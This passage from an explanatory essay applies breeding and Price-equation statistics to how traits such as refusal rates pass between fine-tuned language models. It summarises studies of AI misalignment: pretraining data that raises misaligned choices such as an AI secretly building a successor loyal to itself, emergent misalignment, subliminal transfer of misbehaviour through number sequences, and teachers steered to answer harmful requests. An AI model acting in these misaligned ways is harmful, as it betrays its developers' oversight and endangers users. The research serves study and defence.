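The breeder's equation gives a very different figure. The selection differential, S, is 82.5 − 75 = 7.5, because the parents average 82.5 when each is counted once per derivative. Multiplying this by the slope of 0.2 gives a predicted rise of only 1.5 points. The missing 16 points are the pull at the parental average, k(T − z̄) = 0.8 × (95 − 75). The full response to a pull is therefore

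R = (1 − k)S + k(T − z̄)

The breeder's equation contains only the first part. Working backwards from the result would give a "realized" heritability of 17.5/7.5 = 2.33, which is impossible because a share of variance can't exceed 1.

Choosing the stricter parent more often raised refusals by only 1.5 points, not 7.5, since the average would have been 91 if each parent had left two derivatives. The pull toward the target removed the other 6 points, because models that start closer to the target gain less. For the same reason, the transmission term is 10 with the unequal numbers of derivatives but 16 with equal numbers, even though developers used the same recipe in both cases. Mesoudi similarly cautions that the transmission term measures transformation alone only under narrow conditions, one of which is very weak selection.

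Breeders can solve a related problem with a control herd. If feed improves while they are selecting for milk yield, an unselected herd on the same feed shows how much yield would have risen anyway. For AI models, the control would be a set of derivatives made with the same recipe, with the same number from each parent. Subtracting their average of 91 from 92.5 leaves 1.5, as the breeder's equation predicts. The equation can still forecast the benefit of choosing better parents, but someone has to measure the directional change separately.

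With the uniform fall of 20 points, the breeder's equation would get even the direction of change wrong. It would predict a rise of 7.5 points in refusals, but refusals would fall by 12.5, because selection would contribute 7.5 points and transmission −20. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) simulated a cultural version of this with 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Performers of complicated songs attracted more learners, but the learners forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. Songs became simpler even though selection favoured complicated ones. The decline looked almost the same as in simulations where singers preferred simple songs or chose their teachers at random.

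Nettle explains that the transmission term in genetics is usually close to zero because DNA is copied faithfully, segregation is fair and mutation is undirected. Biologists can therefore often infer selection from a lasting change in a trait. People, however, alter what they learn in consistent ways. In some experiments, each participant hears a story and retells it to the next. Selection is impossible because every version has exactly one successor, but the stories still change in systematic directions.

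Mesoudi replies that the transmission term is often not negligible in genetics either. If it were always zero, average fitness could never fall, but it sometimes does. This weakens the contrast, but he agrees that biased change matters much more in culture. It should matter at least as much in fine-tuned models, because developers train models to change them.

The Hugging Face licence comparisons concern the transmission term of the equation, since they compare children with their own parents. To estimate the selection term, a researcher would need to know whether models with open licences attract more derivatives. If they do, open licences would be spreading through both selection and transmission.

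The Price equation is true by definition, so it cannot forecast anything by itself. It requires the offspring's scores, and it would hold even if they had all scored zero. A forecast requires an assumption about the next round of recipes. If developers build equally often on each of the four derivatives, the average will rise from 92.5 to 94.5 if they keep the target at 95, or fall to 50.5 if they change it to 40. Heritability in the current generation does not indicate which target they will choose.

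### Is cultural transmission really inheritance?

The Price equation requires clear links from parents to offspring. Influence must run only from ancestor to descendant, and it must be possible to identify who influenced whom and measure how strongly. Nettle doubts that human culture has such links, and argues that it is a system of inheritance only as a metaphor or an idealisation.

Ordinary conversation fails this test. Suppose one researcher suggests a theory, another drafts a paper about it, the first finds a flaw, and the second changes the theory. Each has repeatedly influenced the other, so neither is the other's ancestor. Models of guided variation avoid this problem with the assumption that people acquire a trait once and then modify it privately. Nettle accepts that assumption for the sounds of a native language but not for moral or political views, which people revise throughout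 their lives by arguing with others.

If we instead treat each performance of a song as an individual, later performances cannot affect earlier ones, but the Price equation cannot be applied. A performance may draw on hundreds of others, as well as on films and traffic noise. Nettle cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's point that having too many parents amounts to having none. The number of offspring, w, then has no clear value.

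The usual reply is that theories of cultural evolution need only a useful parallel with genetics, not an exact one. Mesoudi points out that researchers have built the differences into their models from the start, and that biological inheritance is untidy too, since bacteria often acquire genes from unrelated bacteria. Many languages and some kinds of artefact do form family trees. He proposes judging the parallel by whether methods borrowed from biology explain things about cultural change that other methods can't. In his reply to Nettle, he adds that whether to call the process "Darwinian" is a question of definition, and that Darwin believed organisms could pass on the effects of using or not using an organ.

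Usefulness is a reasonable test for culture as a whole, but it doesn't help someone who needs a value for w. For AI models, the answer depends on the kind of ancestry. Weight ancestry meets both of Nettle's conditions. A computer copies the parent's weights, and nothing that happens to the copy affects the original file. Even if two developers keep revising each other's models, each file in the resulting chain has a definite parent. The idealisation of copying once and then modifying in private is doubtful for people but accurate for fine-tuning.

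When traits pass through training data, their ancestry is often closer to Nettle's conversation. Suppose a developer collects answers from twenty other models, has people edit some of them and another model filter them, then trains a new model on the result. Nobody can say how many parents the new model has or how much each contributed to its refusals. The Price equation still works if we count only the model that supplied the weights as a parent, but the transmission term then includes the influence of the other twenty, along with everything else the developer did.

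However, accurate copying doesn't make heritability a reliable forecast. In the example of the pull, every step has one parent and copies its weights exactly, but the breeder's equation still misses 16 of the 17.5 points.

### Does improvement build up over generations?

A pull toward a target can change a population much faster than selection, provided that each generation starts from what the previous one gained. Lo and Zhao (2026) quantify this with a theoretical model in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. Each individual chooses between two actions, only one of which succeeds in any generation. A population grows fastest in the long run when the share choosing an action equals the probability that it succeeds. In their main example, one action's probability of success rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and only one individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour.

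They compare three ways of adapting:

| Mechanism | How behaviour changes | Generations to remove 99% of the loss in growth |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Behaviour is fixed, and better-adapted lineages grow faster | About 145 |
| Lamarckian | Each generation also closes 10% of the gap to the best behaviour | About 22 |
| Agent-directed | Each generation also tries a variant that closes up to half of the gap before learning begins | About 6 |

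The Lamarckian rule has the same form as the pull on refusal scores, with k = 0.1. The loss in growth is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so removing 99% of the loss means reducing the gap to a tenth. If each generation closes 10% of the remaining gap, this takes 22 generations, because 0.9²² is about 0.1. Heritable differences between lineages vanish as the population improves, just as the families at 60 and 90 converged on 95, so selection has less to act on.

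Selection is slow here mostly because the adapted lineage starts out rare. Lo and Zhao prove that learning is faster than selection in the long run only if it closes more than a certain fraction of the gap each generation, 7.8% in this example. But learning that closed only 5% a generation would still cut the gap to a tenth in about 45 generations, long before selection had spread the rare lineage. These speeds also depend on the generous assumptions that there is no mutation, that learning always moves toward the target, and that agents never try a variant that makes them worse.

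The target may also be wrong. If an agent's evaluator rewards a behaviour other than the best one, the agent approaches the wrong behaviour just as quickly, and testing more variants only speeds this up. Selection on real results can eventually correct the population, but Lo and Zhao show that this is slow when the error is small. By their formula, if the evaluator's target were 0.55 instead of 0.60, in the long run the remaining loss would halve about every 68 generations. In the refusal example, a flawed test could pull every family toward the same bad score, and the low slope would not reveal the problem.

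Gains may not build up when a language model does the searching. Several systems ask a language model for candidate solutions, pick the best and put them into the next prompt as "parents". Li (2026), in *Dictionaries, Not Darwin*, tested whether this works better than simply asking again. The model had to find the formula behind a set of data, and Li judged success by how well the formula predicted new data outside the original range. Li ran 25 problems three times each, with 100 requests to the model per run.

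Showing the model parent formulas made almost no difference. The median error was 0.045 with them and 0.049 with fresh, independent requests, and each method solved 16 of the 75 runs. When Li gave the model several good parents and told it to combine their best parts, the error rose to 0.200 and the number solved fell to 11. Useful terms from the parents' formulas survived only weakly in later generations.

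Li also found that the quality of the first proposals predicted the final result. In about 96% of comparisons between a successful run and an unsuccessful one, the successful run had better first proposals. Li concludes that the loop resamples instead of evolving, but the 96% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because easy problems would produce both good first proposals and good final formulas even if the parents were helping.

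Li got a more persuasive result by recombining the proposals. A separate program broke 100 independent formulas into their terms, added some standard mathematical terms and searched for the combination of up to six terms that best fitted the training data. It solved 50 of the 75 runs. Four more generations of the same process solved 47, 51, 51 and 51, so nearly all of the benefit came from combining the terms once.

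The result may not hold for every task. On hard versions of a task that involves packing items into bins, showing the model the parents was again not clearly better than making fresh requests, with five wins and three losses. But combining programs from a stored collection won seven comparisons and lost none, and telling the model to combine two parents won eight and lost none with a quarter of the requests. Each method had only nine comparisons, and the equation tests above used a single language model, so the tests could have missed a modest benefit from parents.

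If a language model writes much the same formula whichever parent it sees, the pull k is close to 1, the slope is close to zero, and T is the quality of the model's independent proposals. This would explain why parents made so little difference, but the two methods could also have tied because the model copied the parents' mistakes along with their strengths.

In Li's work, the parents were pieces of text in a prompt, and the language model's weights never changed. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, so it begins with whatever the parent had gained. Experiments are needed to measure how much of that gain survives the next round of training.

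## Crossing base models with recipes

In a public collection of models, developers' habits determine which bases and recipes occur together. In a *crossed experiment*, a researcher avoids this by applying every recipe to every base. Such an experiment can replace heritability for many purposes. It measures differences in score, such as the 20 points between bases A and B, and these don't depend on how common each base or recipe is.

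### Base effects, recipe effects and interaction

Statisticians describe such an experiment in terms of *potential outcomes*, the results of each choice the researcher could make. Let Y(b, r) be the trait score of models made from base b with recipe r, averaged over many seeds. Two bases and two recipes give four potential outcomes, which a researcher can compare in three ways.

| Quantity | Definition | Value in the worked table |
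|---|---|---|
| Base effect under recipe r | Y(A, r) − Y(B, r) | 20 under both recipes |
| Recipe effect on base b | Y(b, 1) − Y(b, 2) | 20 on both bases |
| Interaction | [Y(A, 1) − Y(B, 1)] − [Y(A, 2) − Y(B, 2)] | 0 |

The *main effect* of the base is its average effect over the recipes, and the main effect of the recipe is its average effect over the bases.

In medicine, nobody can observe all the potential outcomes for one person, because someone who takes a drug today can't also go without it today. A trial therefore compares two groups of people and relies on random assignment to make them similar. A laboratory can copy a base model exactly and apply a different recipe to each copy. Since the copies start out identical, any difference after training comes from the recipe or the seed.

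Repeating each combination with several seeds separates these two causes. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a variance of 18, and the researcher trains three models for each combination. The average for each combination then has a variance of 18/3 = 6. A base effect under one recipe is the difference between two such averages, so its variance is 12 and its standard error is about 3.5 points. The main effect of the base is the average of the two base effects, so its standard error is smaller, at 2.4 points. The interaction is the difference between the two base effects, so its variance is 24 and its standard error is 4.9 points.

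With three seeds, a base effect of 20 points would be clear, but an interaction of 5 points would be indistinguishable from noise. To estimate the interaction as precisely as the main effect, the researcher would need 12 seeds for each combination.

### Cross-fostering and reaction norms

Biologists use a similar design called *cross-fostering*. A researcher might swap half the eggs between two nests, so that each pair of parents raises some of its own chicks and some of the other pair's. If the chicks resemble their genetic parents whichever nest they grow up in, genes are more likely to be the cause than food or care. The swap breaks the usual link between genes and home, just as a crossed experiment breaks the link between bases and recipes.

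A chick can grow up only once, however, so the researcher has to compare siblings with different genes. An egg also contains nutrients from the mother, so moving it transfers some of her influence along with her genes. Similarly, a base model carries the effects of everything that happened to it before the experiment, including any earlier fine-tuning.

A researcher can plot the results of a crossed experiment with recipes along the bottom, the trait score up the side, and one line for each base. Geneticists call such a line a *reaction norm* when it shows how one genotype's trait changes across environments. Lewontin argued that geneticists should study reaction norms instead of dividing up variance, because the division describes only the genotypes and environments of one population. Parallel lines mean that base and recipe do not interact. In the following example, the lines cross.

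| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Base B | 50 | 90 | 70 |
| Mean | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Both bases and both recipes average 70, so both main effects are zero. If all four combinations are equally common, the base's share of the variance is also zero, and the geneticists' formula assigns the entire variance of 400 to V(G×E). Yet replacing A with B lowers the score by 40 points under recipe 1 and raises it by 40 points under recipe 2.

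The base's share is zero only because developers use the two recipes equally often. If 90% of the developers using each base chose recipe 1, A's family would average 86 and B's would average 54. The variance between families would be 16² = 256, and the base's share would be 256/400 = 0.64. If 90% chose recipe 2 instead, the share would still be 0.64, but B's family would be the stricter one.

A researcher also can't safely leave out one of the combinations. Someone who tested the other three and assumed that effects add up would predict a score of 50 + 50 − 90 = 10 for base B with recipe 2, but the actual score is 90.

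### Swapping one parent in a simulation

When effects can cancel like this, one remedy is to average their sizes, ignoring their signs. *Machine Zygote* (Saad Saoud, 2026) did this for simulated robots that each have two parents. A parent's "germline" is a list of 102 numbers. Each offspring receives a mutated mixture of its parents' numbers, which a fixed procedure turns into a controller that steers the robot. Saad Saoud froze each controller before testing it, so no offspring could learn.

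He first ran a diallel, in which four founders served as both mothers and fathers in all 16 combinations, with 40 offspring per combination, or 640 in total. The mother and the father each had a statistically significant effect on five of the six traits, all except the time a robot took to recover from a disturbance.

The parents' effects were far from additive, especially for speed. The table splits the variance using Saad Saoud's published test statistics and formulas.

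| Trait | Separate effects of mother and father | Particular pairings | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10% | 28% | 62% |
| Gait frequency | 40% | 13% | 47% |

For speed, nearly three quarters of the parents' contribution came from how particular founders combined. An estimate that counted only additive effects would miss this share. Because the interaction is between two parents, it is closest to the interactions that arise when developers merge models, rather than those between a base model and a recipe.

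Saad Saoud warns that the parents' total share (38% for speed and 53% for gait frequency) is not a heritability. He made the four founders very different from each other instead of sampling them from a population. The parents' share for gait frequency also rose from 53% to 76% when he simplified the procedure that builds the controllers by removing its noise and its changes over time, although the average traits did not change significantly.

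The second experiment measured the effects of the parents directly. Saad Saoud took 60 offspring of founders A and B and rebuilt each one with a different mother, C, and then with a different father, D. He kept everything else the same, including the mutations, the noise and which numbers came from which parent. He recorded how far each trait moved, in either direction.

Replacing the mother changed gait frequency by an average of 2.56 standardized units, and replacing the father changed it by 1.26. These averages ignore the direction of change, so noise alone would make them greater than zero. As a baseline, Saad Saoud kept both parents and redrew the mutations, which changed gait frequency by 0.34 units. Replacing either parent changed the same five traits significantly more than redrawing the mutations did.

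A laboratory could apply this method to fine-tuning by training two base models on the same examples in the same order, recording the size of the difference between them under each recipe, and comparing it with the difference between two seeds on one base model. In the example with crossing lines, the average size of the base effect is 40 points, while the main effect is zero.

### Cross-tuning two language models

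Itzhak and colleagues used a crossed experiment, which they call *cross-tuning*, to find out where language models get their cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate, they asked a model how much of a budget to allocate, with and without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the average answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. They measured 32 biases this way.

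The experiment used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose fine-tuned versions had opposite biases. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to let prior beliefs distort judgements of logic, the fine-tuned T5 scored 0.50 and the fine-tuned OLMo scored −0.32. This difference could have come from the base model, the recipe or both, because the developers had trained the models on different instruction data. T5's data, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format, while OLMo's data, Tulu-2, consists of multi-turn conversations.

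Itzhak and colleagues therefore trained each base model on each dataset, with three seeds per combination. Regardless of dataset, most OLMo models stayed negative and most T5 models stayed positive on the two biases they had picked for their opposite directions.

The study compared models on all 32 biases at once by treating each model's scores as a point in 32-dimensional space and checking whether models lay closer to others with the same base or to others with the same data. The *silhouette score* measures how well each grouping separates the models. If a is a model's average distance to the rest of its own group and b is its average distance to the other group, its score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

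| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Chance | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Only the grouping by base was significantly better than chance. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that instruction data makes only minor adjustments. The result suggests that the base mattered more than the choice between these two datasets, but the base's score of 0.104 is low. Models with different bases were only 12% further apart than models with the same base. When the researchers used the separate scenarios within each bias instead of their average, the scores were 0.066 for the base and 0.034 for the data, and both were significant.

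The comparison also depends on the recipes. Flan and Tulu-2 are both general-purpose datasets, and neither was written to change cognitive biases. A dataset full of examples of resisting anchors might affect anchoring far more than the choice of base model does.

A silhouette score can't reveal an interaction either. With three seeds and no noise, the example with crossing lines would score −0.17 whether we grouped the models by base or by recipe, although both choices matter a lot. There is a hint of an interaction in the real data. When the models were plotted along the two main directions of variation, the first direction separated the two bases almost completely. The second partly separated the OLMo models by instruction data but did not separate the T5 models, so the choice of data may have affected OLMo more.

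The researchers used low-rank adapters instead of full fine-tuning, which may have limited how much the instruction data could change the models. They checked that their models achieved at least 85% of the original fine-tuned models' improvement on a test of general knowledge. The bias scores matched less well. Averaged over the seeds, they correlated with the original models' scores at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

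A second set of models partly addresses this concern. Other developers had already fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Grouping the six models by base again worked better than grouping them by data. But the developers chose their own settings, so two models trained on the same dataset may not have had the same recipe.

It is also unclear which feature of a base model matters, because the main experiment used only two, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and they differ in size, architecture and pretraining data.

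### Changing only the pretraining data

To separate these parts, a laboratory could pretrain the same architecture on different data and then fine-tune every version the same way. Itzhak and colleagues considered this but called it costly and unrealistic. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) have since done it in *Alignment Pretraining* with four base models of 6.9 billion weights, each of which took about 20,000 GPU hours.

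The four base models differed in what their training data contained about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents described AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

Tice and colleagues then presented each model with thousands of situations, each with two possible actions. In one situation, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the article-based questions, but not those in the textbook-based questions.

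| Pretraining data | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four bases then went through the same recipe, which was fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by training to favour the better answer in each of 270,000 pairs. On the article questions, with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary base's derivative chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the derivative of the base trained on text about aligned AI. The base effect under this recipe was therefore 25 points, and it came from the pretraining data rather than from size or architecture.

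Each base came from a single pretraining run, so the 25-point gap includes any chance differences between runs. The study's error bars come from eight ways of formatting the questions and don't cover this variation. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, especially as the same two bases already differed by 36 points before fine-tuning.

The base model trained on text about misaligned AI was 6 points worse than the ordinary base before fine-tuning but better afterwards, so the two reaction norms cross. This reversal is only suggestive, because a 6-point difference could easily be chance variation between runs, and the two bases did not differ on the textbook questions.

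*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that such reversals happen. The researchers pretrained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for offensive content. They varied the posts' share of the data from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, and trained two models with different seeds at each level.

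Untreated models trained on more 4chan posts produced more toxic text. Li and colleagues then applied *activation steering*, which shifts a network's internal signals away from toxicity while it generates text. With strong steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan posts rose, then increased again at the highest levels. Up to a point, the more toxic base model was therefore the better one to steer, and a company that compared the models only before steering would have chosen the wrong one.

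They attribute this to a network having to represent more concepts than it has separate directions for. A concept that is rare in the training data shares a direction with others, so steering away from it also disturbs them. In a tiny network trained on artificial sequences, this overlap fell sharply as a rare type of sequence became more common. Simple classifiers also detected toxicity more accurately from OLMo-1B's internal signals when its training data included 4chan posts. Tice and colleagues suggest that something similar may explain the reversal in their own results.

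Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, so that model's derivatives would not inherit the effects of steering. Whether toxic pretraining data also helps after ordinary fine-tuning is a separate question.

Under the same recipe, the base model can also affect one trait much more than another. *Emergent misalignment* occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes an experiment with synthetic data that varied how often models saw misaligned responses in pretraining, from 32.5% to 100% of examples. All the models then received the same narrow fine-tuning. On the easiest task, misbehaviour spread to other subjects in 15% to 18% of cases, whatever the pretraining data. On the hardest task, the rate rose from about 7% to 15% with more misaligned pretraining data.

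Tice and colleagues tested whether documents about aligned AI would protect a model against emergent misalignment and found no benefit. Their 25-point base effect evidently doesn't guarantee an advantage under every recipe, even for traits that seem closely related.

They also found that the documents had an effect when added after the original pretraining. In another version, they trained the finished ordinary base model on a further billion tokens, half of them from documents about aligned AI. After the common fine-tuning, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. Adding the documents late also allows a cleaner comparison with the ordinary base, because both models share the same earlier training run.

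### When effects multiply

In the worked table, the effects of the base and the recipe are added together. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether a sum or a product better describes subliminal learning, the effect that passed a preference for owls from teacher to student through numbers. They made the teachers and students from checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points during its pretraining. They measured transfer by how much more likely a student was than a control student to name its teacher's preferred animal. The control student was trained on numbers from an untuned model.

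The student's checkpoint is a base model, and the teacher's numbers are part of the recipe. Pairing every teacher checkpoint with every student checkpoint therefore gives a crossed experiment. However, the teacher affects only the data, and checkpoints from one training run are much more alike than the base models developers usually choose between.

For each of 13 combinations of a preference and a small Pythia model, the researchers built a grid of 13 teacher checkpoints by 13 student checkpoints. Each cell was an average over five ways of training the teacher and three seeds for the student. They compared two formulas for the transfer M from teacher t to student s:

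M(t,s) = a(t) + b(s) + μ

M(t,s) = a(t) × b(s)

They hid a fifth of the cells, fitted each formula to the rest, predicted the hidden cells, and repeated this until they had predicted every cell. The table shows the resulting R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. It also includes four smaller grids for OLMo models with about a billion weights.

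| Grids | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 13 Pythia grids | 0.79 to 0.96 | 0.52 to 0.76 |
| Three OLMo grids | 0.86 to 0.91 | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| Remaining OLMo grid | 0.32 | 0.14 |

The product predicted better than the sum in all 17 grids, although neither worked well in the last one. Both formulas have 25 adjustable numbers for a 13-by-13 grid, so greater flexibility doesn't explain the product's advantage. Adding a term for pairs of checkpoints from nearby points in pretraining raised the range for the Pythia grids to 0.90–0.97, so some of the transfer also depended on the particular pair.

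If effects multiply, the size of a teacher's effect depends on the student. Suppose two teachers have factors of 1 and 4, and two students have factors of 2 and 10.

| | Weak student | Strong student |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 2 | 10 |
| Strong teacher | 8 | 40 |

Replacing the weak teacher with the strong one adds 6 points for the weak student and 30 for the strong one, which is an interaction of 24 points. The variance is 81 for the teacher, 100 for the student and 36 for the interaction, so additive effects account for 181/217 = 83% of the total. On a logarithmic scale, though, the product becomes a sum:

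log M(t,s) = log a(t) + log b(s)

The strong teacher now has the same effect on both students, since it multiplies transfer by four for each. The interaction is zero and additive effects account for all the variance, although the models have not changed. Narrow-sense heritability counts only additive variance, so it also depends on the scale a researcher chooses.

The purpose of the study should determine the scale. Logarithms are convenient for testing whether a teacher has the same proportional effect on every student. Someone who wants to know how many more harmful requests a model will refuse needs the answer in percentage points. Logarithms are undefined when the measured transfer is zero or negative, which noise can cause when the true effect is small.

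When reaction norms cross, base A scores above base B under recipe 1 and below it under recipe 2. Rescaling the scores can't remove this interaction as long as it preserves their order. A reversal like the one Li and colleagues found is therefore a firmer result than an interaction in which one base is always ahead but by varying amounts.

A reliable formula could greatly reduce the number of combinations researchers need to test in a crossed experiment. If transfer were exactly a product and had no noise, one row and one column of a 13-by-13 grid (25 combinations) would be enough to calculate all 169. But researchers have to test many other combinations before trusting the formula. In the remaining OLMo grid, the fit was still poor when Tang and colleagues analysed each student seed separately and when they left out any one way of training the teacher.

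### Predicting the effect of a new recipe

A formula can fill in missing combinations of bases and recipes that a researcher has already tested, but it has no estimate for a new recipe. Tang and colleagues came close to testing prediction for a new recipe. For the Pythia grids, they took the teacher and student factors from some versions of the teacher's training and used them to predict transfer under another version. They had to use results from the new version to adjust the overall size of the effect, but the pattern across checkpoints then mostly carried over, with R² from 0.67 to 0.91. The versions differed only in training settings and all taught the same preference, so a recipe with a different purpose could be much harder to predict.

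Testing more recipes helps show how much the base effect varies. Suppose a laboratory picks ten recipes at random from a long list and finds that the effect of choosing base A instead of B averages 20 points, with a standard deviation of 8 between recipes. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect over the whole list is about 14 to 26 points. The 95% prediction interval for a single new recipe from the list is about 1 to 39 points. Testing hundreds of recipes would make the first interval very narrow, but the second would still run from about 4 to 36 because the effect differs between recipes. Neither interval applies to a recipe that a developer writes for a purpose the list doesn't cover.

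Tice and colleagues' 25-point effect comes from one recipe, so it has this limitation. Most of the safety examples in that recipe concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test questions were about deception and seeking power. A recipe aimed at those behaviours might bring all four bases to a similar level. The researchers also did not try reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and is now common at leading laboratories. Even with the same recipe, the effect might shrink if other developers fine-tuned the derivatives again.

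## Changing the parent and following the trait

To find out whether an effect survives another round of training, a researcher can copy a parent model, add a trait to the copy and leave the original unchanged. The researcher then produces offspring from both models using the same recipe. Apart from seed noise, any difference between the two sets of offspring comes from the change to the parent.

### The retention factor

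Let P₁ and P₀ be the trait scores of the treated and untreated parents, and O₁ and O₀ the average scores of their offspring. The retention factor is

t = (O₁ − O₀)/(P₁ − P₀)

Suppose a base model refuses 60% of harmful requests and a laboratory trains a copy of it to refuse 90%. If the next recipe lowers every model's score by 20 points, the offspring score 40 and 70, and t is 30/30 = 1. If the recipe instead moves every score toward 95, as in the earlier example, the offspring score 88 and 94, and t is 6/30 = 0.2. The recipe alone causes the change in the untreated family, so subtracting that family's score removes any directional change that both families share.

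These two values equal the parent-offspring slopes calculated earlier because every parent in those examples received the same recipe. The slope is misleading when developers match recipes to parents. Suppose an offspring scores 40 points plus half its parent's score, and a strict recipe then adds 10 points while a permissive one subtracts 10. If developers apply the strict recipe to parents at 90 and the permissive one to parents at 60, the offspring score 95 and 60. The slope is 35/30 = 1.17, but an experiment that changes the parent and keeps either recipe fixed gives a retention factor of 0.5.

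The slope also requires parents that already differ. If every available parent scores 60, the slope is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The experiment needs only one base model, because the researcher creates the difference between the parents.

The difference between the parents has to be large, however. If each offspring average has a standard error of 3 points, the difference between two of them has a standard error of 4.2. Dividing by a parental difference of 30 gives an error of 0.14 in t, but dividing by a difference of 4 gives an error of more than 1. Ideally, the untreated parent should receive a placebo, such as the same amount of training on neutral examples, because training can change a model in ways unrelated to the intended trait.

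### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some of the closest measurements come from research on subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires its teacher's trait from data that don't mention it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Their teachers had a trait, such as a preference for owls or a broad tendency to misbehave, and generated only number sequences. Students trained on the numbers acquired the trait.

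In these experiments, the teacher and student had to share a base model or match in behaviour. Nature Asia's summary gives the example of a GPT-4.1 teacher with a GPT-4.1 student. It also reports the researchers' caution that favourite animals and trees are simple traits, and that more complex ones need further study.

A simplified calculation shows why a shared base matters. Suppose fine-tuning moves the teacher's weights by a small amount D. Its outputs on any set of prompts then change by about JD, where the matrix J converts small changes in weights into changes in outputs. Now suppose a student starts from the same base and takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared error between its outputs and the teacher's. This step moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJD, where η is the learning rate. The inner product of this movement with D is η|JD|², which can't be negative, so the student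 never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. A student with a different base has a different J, so this guarantee doesn't hold.

Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result for sufficiently small steps. It doesn't determine how much of a trait passes over thousands of larger steps or rule out transfer between unrelated models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of meanings. With numbers, though, a student usually acquires the trait only if it has the same weight ancestry as its teacher.

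### A retention factor for harmful answers

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a trait passes from teacher to student. Their "transfer ratio" has the same formula as the retention factor. They made two teachers less likely to refuse by using activation steering, which alters a network's internal signals but not its weights. A student trained on a steered teacher's answers might still become less likely to refuse.

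Each teacher answered 1,000 harmless prompts with and without steering. The researchers kept only the prompts for which both answers were usable. They trained a control student on the unsteered answers and other students on answers steered at five strengths, then gave every model 100 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of these requests that each model answered unsafely.

| Steering strength | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | Retention | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Retention |
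|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | | 1 | 2 | |
| 0.10 | 23 | 12 | 0.32 | 14 | 1 | −0.08 |
| 0.15 | 59 | 25 | 0.35 | 45 | 5 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 83 | 41 | 0.44 | 94 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 92 | 60 | 0.61 | 97 | 33 | 0.32 |

At the weakest strength, 0.05, the retention factor for Qwen2.5 was 1.00, but this came from just one extra unsafe answer each from the teacher and the student. Retention is imprecise even when the scores are larger. The Llama-2 student's score of 25 has a 95% confidence interval of 17.5 to 34.3, which alone puts its retention between 0.17 and 0.35.

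Retention also depended on the strength of the treatment. The Llama-2 students changed little until their teacher was answering nearly every harmful request. For Qwen2.5, the last increase in steering raised the student's score by 19 points but the teacher's by only 9, because the teacher's score was already close to 100. Part of the rise in retention from 0.44 to 0.61 therefore occurred because the teacher's score couldn't go above 100. A result found at one strength may not hold for a weaker or stronger change to the parent.

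The experiment is weaker evidence that traits pass through unrelated data, because the teachers wrote ordinary prose and the filter removed broken answers but not answers that showed a reduced tendency to refuse. König and colleagues also did not steer the teachers in random directions for comparison, so some of the students' unsafe answers may reflect general damage from training on a steered model's text.

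### Ten generations of owls

König and colleagues followed the trait for one step and asked whether it would accumulate over several. Vo and colleagues answered that question for the preference for owls, using the lineages described earlier, in which every generation restarted from the same Qwen2.5 model. They asked each student 20 questions that invited it to choose an animal, three times each, and counted the answers that named an owl. The untreated model never named an owl in 300 answers.

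They also measured the trait inside the network. Owl training shifts a teacher's internal signals away from the untreated model's, and their *probe* measures how far a student has moved in the same direction. For each lineage, they took this direction from the other two lineages' teachers. The table gives averages for the three lineages, and its probe readings come from layer 24 of 28.

| Generation | Answers naming an owl | Probe reading as a fraction of the teacher's |
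|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 55.6% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 21.1% | 0.575 |

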